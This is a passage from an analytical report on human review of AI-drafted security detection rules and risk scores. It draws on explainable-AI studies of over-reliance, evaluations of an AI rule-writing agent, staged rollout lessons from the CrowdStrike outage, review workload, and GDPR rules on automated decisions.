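Singh and Mulgund report in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that security professionals shift their attention from the signal to the explanation. When a reviewer has only a minute, reading the rationale leaves less time to check the logs, where a mistake in the rationale would show up.

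### Four styles of explanation in a security dashboard

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, scored participants' decisions against answers that two senior analysts had checked in advance. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with IT security backgrounds each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with an AI recommendation beside every alert. Each participant used all four styles of explanation, for four alerts each, in an order that varied between participants.

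The confidence display used bars and shading to show how sure the AI was. The written rationale went from an observation to a conclusion in two or three sentences. A typical counterfactual was that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals included sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let the participant open a written rationale beneath it.

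| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices tended to over-trust them, while several practitioners hesitated to trust free-form prose. Counterfactuals took the most effort to use. Accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactuals and the hybrid.

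All four displays in the table included some kind of explanation, and nobody worked with the bare recommendation or without the AI. The range in accuracy, from 65% to 82%, is therefore a difference between explanations, and the study can't rule out that any of the four is worse than no explanation.

The numbers are also small. Each style got 96 judgements, so the best and worst displays were about 17 correct answers apart. Oddly, the hybrid combined the two styles that did worst on their own. The reported significance is also hard to reconcile with so few judgements. By a rough calculation, if the judgements were independent, differences of this size would give an F statistic (which compares the differences between styles with chance variation) of about 3, but Rajhans reports 18.42. Alerts that nearly everyone got right, or nearly everyone got wrong, could explain some of the gap.

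The biggest problem is that Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how participants did on the alerts it got wrong. If the AI was usually right, participants could have scored better just by agreeing with it more, like the reviewer of the 100 rules. The last two rows of the table don't rule this out. Changed decisions are counted whether the participant moved towards the right answer or away from it. The paper calls its trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Well-calibrated trust would be high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, so a rise from 54 to 78 could just as well be growing over-reliance.

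Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The paper describes its recommendations as preliminary and calls for larger field studies. The novices' trust in fluent prose is its most credible finding, because larger experiments outside security have had similar results.

### When the AI is wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) analyzed people's responses to right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each overall figure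 below is the average of the figures in the two columns before it.

| Shown with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 3.9 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 5.4 |

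Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but people caught fewer of Theta's errors. When an answer came with only an explanation, people rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong, so judging the quality of the explanation did not help them spot errors.

Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference probably comes from other differences between people who open links and people who don't.

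People also did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, as three of the twelve did. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People got 30.3% of these three questions right, compared with 16.7% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. Three questions are very few, and they may have been easier. If the effect is real, better models could make a reviewer's job harder in one respect, because their remaining mistakes will come with fewer visible contradictions.

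The best display for overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved as they did in this experiment but the AI were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 75% with explanations alone and about 71% with sources alone. But people would catch nearly twice as many errors with sources. An organisation that chooses a display by overall accuracy could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

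Researchers had seen this pattern before language models wrote the explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that studies reporting a benefit from explanations had mostly used an AI much better than people at the task. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI alone reached 87.0%, and people with the AI's help reached 74.6%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI more often would have raised their accuracy with its help, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

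Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from the US law school admission test. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence, because they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

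Readable models, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, did not solve this problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula and its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment.

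This result comes from laypeople judging one case at a time, so it does not refute most of Rudin's argument. Someone approving the pricing model could have seen the $350,000 and asked what happens to apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of maps that highlight the parts of an image an AI relied on. Many found no benefit, and some found harm. When people had to judge the image, any benefit usually came in cases the AI got right, but when they had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output, it usually came in cases the AI got wrong. If risk scores work the same way, feature attributions are more useful to the person approving the scoring model than to the analyst reviewing one account, which supports keeping those two jobs apart.

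### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, if an AI reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't make the answer this easy to check. An AI might call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects. The highlighting may be faithful, but the reader still has to read to the end to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

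For a single decision, then, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than ease of checking. It doesn't matter how the AI found the path, as long as the path is open. Faithfulness still matters to someone approving a model, who needs to know how it will behave on future cases.

They support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and people and AI together outperformed either alone in every case. Of the other 24, which include a fraud-detection task, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but people performed as well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence.

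The thesis may fit these studies so neatly because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were public. One of the five successes is a trivia quiz that also seems to appear in the paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld. That paper counts it among the studies where people and AI together did not beat the AI alone. The thesis does fit the later experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which links to sources made checking easier and people caught more errors. But even an easy check works only if someone does it, and the 189 people who never clicked did not.

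The thesis applies well to detection rules. Suppose a note says the office rule would have caught last month's malicious document. If the note includes the log record of Word starting PowerShell, the reviewer can compare it with the rule's two conditions in under a minute. A note calling the rule "highly effective" gives the reviewer nothing to compare. If an explanation of the Snort rule that watched the wrong port had quoted the correct port from the network inventory, the reviewer would have seen the two numbers side by side.

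Such checks often work in only one direction. An open path proves that the maze has a way through, but a blocked path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a matching record proves that the rule catches one version of the attack, but no collection of records can prove that it catches every version. Replay tests have the same limit, which is why the careful reviewer missed the quarterly accounts script.

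Checking a comparison takes even more evidence. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and an AI that picks one as the nearest. To verify that choice, a person needs to see the shortest path to each exit, not just to the one the AI picked. Likewise, if an AI recommends its own draft over the broader published office rule, the reviewer needs to see what each rule matched and missed on the same logs.

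Risk scores are much harder to check. An intruder either is or isn't using the account that scored 8% because of a login from Lisbon, and both outcomes are compatible with that score. Testing it requires a record of many similar cases, which whoever approves the model is responsible for collecting. EPSS scores are also hard to check because they cover the next 30 days, so the outcome isn't known at the time of review.

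The reviewer can still check whether there is an intruder, and an explanation is useful if it makes that check easy. If a note shows that the login came from a hotel in Lisbon and gives the laptop's serial number, the reviewer has a reason to phone the employee and can look up the laptop in the equipment list. A bar showing that the new country added 50 points doesn't help with that check. Ndichu and colleagues think counterfactuals suit SOCs for a similar reason, because they suggest what to investigate.

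Fok and Weld also object to judging over-reliance by whether the AI's answer turns out to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it is sensible for an unsure person to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgement. This is fairer to reviewers, who can't know the outcome in advance. But a reviewer could meet that standard by approving everything from a good enough AI. They would then never catch a fault, so an organisation that accepts this doesn't need a reviewer.

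### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the problem starts with the recommendation itself. Once the software recommends an answer, people tend to fix on it, and the explanation then gives them reasons to accept it. Miller proposes that the software instead provide evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, and leave the conclusion to them.

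If an account shows a login from a new country and unusual downloads, the two main hypotheses might be that an intruder is using it or that the employee is on a work trip. The login fits both, so it does little to separate them. A conference in the employee's calendar would favour the trip, while downloads from a project she has never worked on would favour the intruder. The new country got the longest bar in the invented scoring formula, although it is the least useful fact here.

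Experiments on showing people evidence without a recommendation have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people shown only evidence made better decisions than people given a recommendation, relied less on wrong output, and took about as long. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence. The approach depends on people weighing the evidence, which removing the recommendation doesn't guarantee.

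The amount of evidence may matter as well. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, to classify network alerts. The software presented evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Participants classified 65.4% of the alerts correctly when they saw every feature of the traffic and 86.5% when the software selected which features to show. The software alone got 75.0% right. The selection also cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. Much of the gain in accuracy came from harmless traffic that resembled an attack, which nobody classified correctly when shown every feature but 7 of the 13 did when shown the selection.

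Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when participants could switch between the selection and the full set, though this version always came last, so they may have been tired. Each figure rests on only 52 judgements. Participants worked without a recommendation, so the study doesn't test Miller's main claim. Its results fit the apartment experiments, in which extra detail seems to have distracted people from the case they were judging.

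An AI-drafted rule is already a recommendation, so the approach can't fully apply to it. The drafting system could still present evidence against its draft, such as harmless programs in last month's logs that the rule matched and versions of the attack that it missed. It should find this evidence by running the rule, because a language model can write plausible objections to any rule, even a good one.

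Miller intends the method for fairly high-stakes decisions that are rare enough for people to explore the options. That excludes most alert triage. Rajhans's participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, which is too little time to weigh two hypotheses properly. A rule may run for years after approval, so the reviewer can reasonably spend an hour on the evidence for and against it.

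## Review procedures that make checking possible

Reviewing an AI-drafted rule is useful only if the reviewer has evidence to check it against. Most of that evidence comes from running the rule on old logs, on recorded attacks and finally on live machines. The table covers the process from a rule's submission to the months after its deployment.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
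| Syntax check | Rules that won't load or convert | Valid rules that match the wrong thing |
| Replay test | Harmless activity in the stored logs that sets the rule off | Harmless activity from outside that period |
| Test on held-out attacks | Rules that fit one example too closely | Attacks that nobody recorded |
| Reviewer's own judgement | Loose exclusions, local exceptions, conditions an attacker can dodge | Faults outside the reviewer's knowledge |
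| Written grounds | Approvals with no reason behind them | Plausible reasons that nobody checked |
| Second reviewer | The first reviewer's slips | Faults that both overlook |
| Alert-only running | False alerts under present conditions | Rare events, and attacks that don't come during the trial |
| Limited deployment | Crashes and wrongful blocking | Faults that only other machines or later events trigger |
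| Later re-review | Rules that have broken or gone out of date | Whatever breaks before the next review |

The cheap steps come first, so that nobody spends 25 minutes reading a rule that doesn't load.

### Replaying the past

Suppose the AI submits the office rule with its exclusion for the finance script. The exclusion ignores any shell whose command line contains "quarterly". The rule passes the syntax check and moves to a replay test.

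Longer stored logs make a replay more likely to include infrequent activity. A script that runs once every three months has about a one in three chance of running in a given 30-day window. A replay over 100 days would include it, if the organisation keeps logs for that long.

Someone also has to decide which matches are harmless. If an intruder was already in the network during the replay period, the logs also contain the intruder's activity. A reviewer who assumes every match is a false alert could approve an exclusion that hides a real break-in, so it is worth investigating a few matches before letting the AI exclude them.

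Replay can also give a poor forecast of workload. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a system for catching passengers who abused a company's promotional offers. Replayed on data from October and November, when the abuse was at its height, the system flagged thousands of passengers a day. The company then paused some promotions, and after the system went live on 19 December, it flagged at most about 300 a day. Anyone who had used the replay to plan staffing would have hired far too many people, even though the replay wasn't wrong.

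Replaying logs can't show whether a rule catches attacks unless the logs contain some. The reviewer needs attacks that the drafting system had no access to, because otherwise the system could fit its rule to them.

### Sublime Security's test of its own rule writer

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) tests ADÉ, an AI agent that writes rules for spotting malicious emails and submits them to a human reviewer. The researchers work for Sublime Security, the company that built ADÉ. They removed a rule written by Sublime's specialists from the agent's reference material, then gave the agent one malicious email that the rule would have caught. ADÉ analysed the email, drafted a rule, searched past emails with it and revised it. The researchers then compared the new rule with the specialists' rule on about 45,000 emails submitted to Sublime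 over 14 days, and repeated the exercise for other rules.

They used three metrics. The first is an accuracy score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{U}{TP+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious emails the rule matched, $FP$ is the number of harmless emails it matched, and $U$ is the number of malicious emails that no other Sublime rule matched. The first fraction is precision, and the second is higher when the rule catches malicious emails that the others miss.

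The second metric is robustness, which software estimates from the text of the rule. The estimate rises for conditions on behaviour, such as whether the sender is new to the company, and falls for exact matches on things an attacker can easily change, such as a domain name. The third metric is the cost of getting a rule through the syntax check, which is the price per attempt times the number of attempts.

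These are the totals and averages for the 11 rules with published results. An email that two rules matched counts twice.

| | Specialists' rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails matched | 3,345 | 740 |
| Harmless emails matched | 66 | 16 |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Average accuracy score | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average brittleness (0–100, lower is better) | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| Cost of the language model per rule | – | $1.51 to $5.13 |

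ADÉ's rules were about as precise as the specialists' but matched fewer than a quarter as many malicious emails. The accuracy score reflects little of that difference because it has no term for missed attacks. For fake voicemail notifications, ADÉ's rule matched 6 malicious emails and the specialists' rule matched 304, yet ADÉ's scored higher (0.92 against 0.83) because it had no false matches. Bertiger and colleagues point out that nobody can count the attacks a real system missed, but in this test the specialists' matches would have given at least a partial count of the attacks ADÉ missed.

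They also call the comparison somewhat "apples to oranges", since the specialists had seen a large collection of attacks and ADÉ had seen one email. That difference probably explains much of the narrowness. Many AI drafts also start from a single sample or report, so a reviewer should expect the same weakness in them.

The company had a hand in every part of the test. Its staff chose the rules, picked the example emails, labelled the data and designed the score. They list 18 rules but report results for 11. The results hardly flatter the product, so deliberate favouritism seems unlikely, but some of the choices may have helped ADÉ anyway:

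- Sublime publishes its main rules, so the underlying language model may have read the "missing" ones during training.
- Removing one rule at a time leaves its close relatives in place. Two of the 18 look for JavaScript hidden in the same type of image file.
- The researchers held out rules, not emails. The paper doesn't say whether the past emails that ADÉ searched while revising its drafts overlapped with the test emails.
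- At least 2,428 of the 45,000 emails were malicious, more than one in twenty. Attacks are probably much rarer in a company's whole mail flow, where precision could be very different.

The robustness figures are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because no one tried to evade the rules. Bertiger and colleagues leave tests on altered attacks for future work.

The method is still a good one, and customers can use it themselves. An organisation can hide one of its trusted rules from the AI, supply a single example of the attack, and compare the AI's rule with the hidden one on the organisation's logs. It would learn more from this test than from a vendor's average.

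### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Tests can't show whether an exclusion is too broad or whether finance is about to replace its script, so reviewers must use their own judgement. People judge less independently once they have seen an AI's answer, so a review procedure can require them to record their own view first. For a risk score, the reviewer would read the logs and record "intruder", "harmless" or "can't tell" before seeing the score. A reviewer has to see a drafted rule to judge it, but can read the conditions and write down what they will match and miss before opening the AI's rationale.

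The idea owes much of its popularity to an early experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The experiment used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. That rose to 27% when the software made people decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the added steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. These steps made no difference to overall accuracy, and people found the versions of the software that used them more complex.

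Newer tests with professionals are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through difficult cases, either with an AI from the start or with the AI only after recording their own answers. Doctors who judged first scored 82% and those who started with the AI scored 85%, not a significant difference. But doctors who judged first did significantly worse, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

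This evidence is inconclusive for security. The AI alone scored close to 90%, while doctors without it scored 75%. Deferring to the AI more would therefore have raised doctors' scores whether or not they caught its errors, as in the study of fake hotel reviews.

Other studies suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects reviewers from its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who had already made their own estimates still moved towards an AI's suggestion, whether or not it was better than their own. They gave their own estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who consulted an AI as a separate step agreed with it more than doctors who used it throughout, but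 were no more accurate. Only eleven doctors took part, and all the trainees were in the group that used the AI throughout, so the difference in agreement may not be due to when the doctors used it.

Judging first can also lead to errors. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. A reviewer who has wrongly decided that a login is harmless may therefore become more certain when the AI makes the same mistake, and may dismiss the AI when it is right.

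Showing people the evidence first also doesn't seem to train them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 adults practised checking health claims, some with the AI's answer first and some with the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and possibly a little worse.

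Judging first takes a little more time. It added 57 seconds to cases that took Everett's doctors about ten and a half minutes, though that difference could be chance. Leaving out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, about 15%. All six were in the group that had to judge first, so some people will skip the step if the software lets them. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-assessment tool that requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before the AI's appears beside it, but doesn't measure whether this improves decisions.

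Reviewers are also more likely to answer "can't tell" if the form offers that option before the score is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 36% of people in one study and 44% in another declined to judge when they had no AI to consult. The option of asking an AI nearly eliminated such answers, even before anyone had seen its advice. "Can't tell" is often the right answer about an account, and it should lead to a phone call.

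On this evidence, judging first is worth the extra minute or two when the reviewer may know something the model doesn't, but it mostly adds delay when the model is simply better at the task.

### Written grounds and second reviewers

Many approval forms have a box for the reviewer's reasons, but filling it in may not improve the decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots on 150 people. Without warnings, people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 53.7%. When they had to write a response to the same warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. The task was quite unlike approving a rule, but the result is a reason to doubt that writing makes people think harder.

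What reviewers write in the box probably matters more than whether the box exists. Someone who never opened the draft could write "Rule looks sound", and so could a language model. Writing "Matches record 4471 from laptop FIN-12, and Priya in finance confirmed that the script runs on the first Monday of the quarter" requires two checks, and a colleague can verify both. Whoever reviews the rule next year can also see from the note why an exclusion exists. Planting known faults in the queue can then show whether reviewers really did the checks.

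A second reviewer helps most if they make different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults independently will together catch 84%. The second adds almost nothing if both lack the same knowledge, such as which processes the finance team runs each quarter. Seeing the first reviewer's approval is also likely to weaken the second check, so the two should review separately.

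The second reviewer may well be another AI, which makes shared mistakes more of a concern. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of one older model, GPT-4o, each sort the same 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by policy topic. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic but the human coders had chosen a different one, which was about one in five of the questions where the set-ups were unanimous. Models from different companies might share fewer errors, but an organisation should measure that before counting their agreement as confirmation.

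An AI reviewer also needs to work without seeing the human's answer, which is safer than telling it to ignore the answer. Everett and colleagues instructed theirs to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway.

### Going live in stages

A rule that passes review can first run in alert-only mode, where it records matches but blocks nothing. Sublime's rules normally work this way permanently, because a model or an analyst then checks the matches. A scoring model can likewise start by calculating scores without locking any accounts.

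Running a rule in alert-only mode tests it on current data, but a trial with no alerts doesn't prove that the rule works well. A rule that averages three false alerts a fortnight still has about a 5% chance of raising none in a given fortnight. A rule may also raise no alerts because the logs lack a field it needs to match anything. The team can check for this by staging the attack on a live test machine and seeing whether the rule raises an alert.

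The next step is limited deployment, first on a few machines and then on larger groups. The outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024 shows what can happen without it. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows on customers' computers and receives frequent small files that, much like detection rules, describe behaviour to look for. Human engineers wrote the faulty file that caused the outage, but an AI-drafted rule could be released the same way.

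CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every rule built on the template had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing one.

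One of two new rules released on 19 July did specify the last field. The validator, which serves as a syntax check, passed it because it was also designed for 21 values. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Earlier tests had missed the fault because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, as did the first rules on the template that went to customers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for the release: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the four previous releases. A reviewer could easily approve an AI-drafted rule on the same grounds.

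CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had left more than 8 million Windows systems restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, but did not do this for detection files. Affected machines crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant activity, so sending the file to a few hundred machines first would almost certainly have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, with a waiting period between groups, and gives customers more control over when they receive updates.

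A staged rollout reveals a fault only if something in the first group triggers it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a Google Cloud outage that year in which a code change had gone out region by region without trouble. The faulty code ran only after a later policy change, which no region had received during the rollout. The office rule could fail the same way. If the rule blocks programs, a February trial will go smoothly even on finance's laptops, but the rule will stop the accounts script when it runs in April. The first group should therefore include machines from different departments, and someone should be able to switch the rule off quickly at any later date.

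Re-review covers what changes after approval. It is useful to schedule it for a fixed date and also to trigger it after events such as a new version of the logging software, a new model behind a risk score, or an alert count far outside its usual range. If a rule has produced no alerts for a year, it may have stopped working, or the rare attack it detects may not have occurred. Repeating the staged attack is the quickest way to find out.

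### Sixty rules a week

If an AI submits 60 rules a week and these checks take 25 minutes per rule, a reviewer needs 25 hours a week. A reviewer with only 10 hours could spend 10 minutes on each rule, which may be enough to read the conditions and glance at the replay results, but probably not to phone finance. Alternatively, the reviewer could examine 24 rules properly and leave 36 waiting. At 25 minutes each, the 111 rules that AutoSigma drafted from five threat reports would take more than 46 hours.

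When an AI's confidence scores determine which drafts go to a human, the number sent can depend heavily on technical details. In Yorke's results, a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another, although the two set-ups were similarly accurate. For 60 drafts a week, that would mean about one review every two weeks under the first and about 25 a week under the second. The scores weren't calibrated, and in some set-ups the software may have read them before the model reached its final answer.

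Programmers already face this problem on a larger scale. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, but the study found no sign that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI use. For contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

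Less review doesn't necessarily mean worse results, at least by the usual measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, monthly changes per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that undid earlier work did not rise.

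That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also suggests that not every skipped review lets a fault through, since many reviews would have found nothing. Automated review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%, may also have caught some of the faults.

Reversions reveal only the faults that someone notices, traces to a particular change and chooses to fix by undoing it. He and colleagues warn that reversions don't capture all defects, incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. The share of changes that are reverted can also stay flat while the number of reversions grows. By one estimate, reversions per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. Reversions would be an even worse measure for detection rules, because people so rarely notice missed attacks.

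An organisation with 10 hours of reviewing time should probably start by asking the AI for fewer rules. It can then let automated tests reject weak drafts and reserve the full 25-minute review for rules that block programs, contain exclusions or cover many machines. A rule that only records matches on one server can get a shorter review. The reviewer also needs the authority to send drafts back when the queue grows, which for some high-risk systems is a legal question as well as a practical one.

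### Whether good tests make explanations unnecessary

An organisation might reasonably drop the explanations and approve whatever passes testing, since tests take little effort to run and reviewers are scarce. A test shows what a rule does, while a rationale only describes what it is supposed to do. If a rule catches ten out of ten held-out attacks and raises two false alerts in 100 days of logs, a paragraph on why it works adds little. It may even do harm, because people readily agree with a well-written explanation of a wrong answer.

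Medical evidence offers some support for this view. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 1,508 readings in which clinicians assessed possible melanomas. The clinicians' results were better than when they worked alone, by 0.084 with the AI's support and by 0.071 when that support included explanations. The explanations had no detectable benefit, and with or without them the clinicians did slightly worse than the AI alone. An organisation that had tested that AI thoroughly would have gained nothing by explaining its answers to the clinicians.

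The argument is strongest where future cases resemble the test cases. Security departs from that in three ways.

The test data includes only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded, so the ten held-out attacks are not a random sample of future ones. Even if they were, catching all ten would be compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The exclusion for "quarterly" would pass every test here, because it removes the false alerts from finance and none of the ten attackers happened to use the word. A reviewer who reads the exclusion can see within seconds that an attacker could evade the rule by including "quarterly".

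Systems also change after testing, so something that passed a test can later fail. CrowdStrike's template worked until a rule used its last field. The office rule would stop working if an update to the logging software renamed `ParentImage`. A reviewer who knows the rule depends on that field can tell which updates call for a new test, which a passing result alone doesn't show.

Attackers can read public rules, buy the same security products that defenders use and adjust their malware until no alert appears. A catch rate measured on last year's attacks is therefore likely to fall once a rule is in wide use. To estimate how quickly, the reviewer must understand the rule well enough to know which conditions an attacker can easily change.

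Organisations should run more tests to catch problems like these. An AI could generate hundreds of variants of an attack, including some with odd words in the command line, and the software could rerun them every night. But someone still has to decide which variants to include, and nobody would think to put "quarterly" in a command line without having read the exclusion. More tests on the same dataset also would not have exposed the decision tree that relied on start times.

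For detection rules, good tests can replace the AI's account of why its draft is good, but the reviewer still needs to understand what each condition does to decide what to test next. An explanation is useful if it identifies something the reviewer can test, such as a variant the rule may miss or a field it depends on.

A large scoring model has no conditions for a reviewer to read, so its approval must rest more heavily on tests, which is a reason to give the approval an expiry date. A SOC might approve an account-scoring model for three months, check its scores against what investigators found in that time, and renew the approval only if the threshold still gives the error rates the reviewer accepted.

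## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An organisation can mostly decide for itself who approves a rule like the office one and what that person must know. The rule monitors programs on machines, so approving it is part of change control, the procedure an organisation follows when it alters its own systems. Some organisations must have such a procedure by law; the Digital Operational Resilience Act, for instance, requires EU banks to test, assess and approve changes to their systems. General data protection law also applies, since logs contain a lot of personal data. Neither law specifies what an approver must understand about a detection rule.

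Under the UK GDPR, stricter rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out all three conditions in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It gives the example of software that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud, which can be significant because the customer loses access to their money.

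The same action can be significant for one person and trivial for another. A salaried employee who loses access for twenty minutes is inconvenienced, while a courier whose account is locked for a day loses a day's income. The ICO advises applying the legal safeguards to every such decision unless the organisation can confidently tell which people would be significantly affected. A SOC that locks accounts automatically should therefore find out whose income depends on account access before it treats lockouts as purely technical.

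### Article 22 and two judgments on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

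The GDPR has no fourth exception for security. Its recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, mention fraud monitoring and the security of a service as reasons a law might authorise automated decisions, but an organisation still has to point to such a law.

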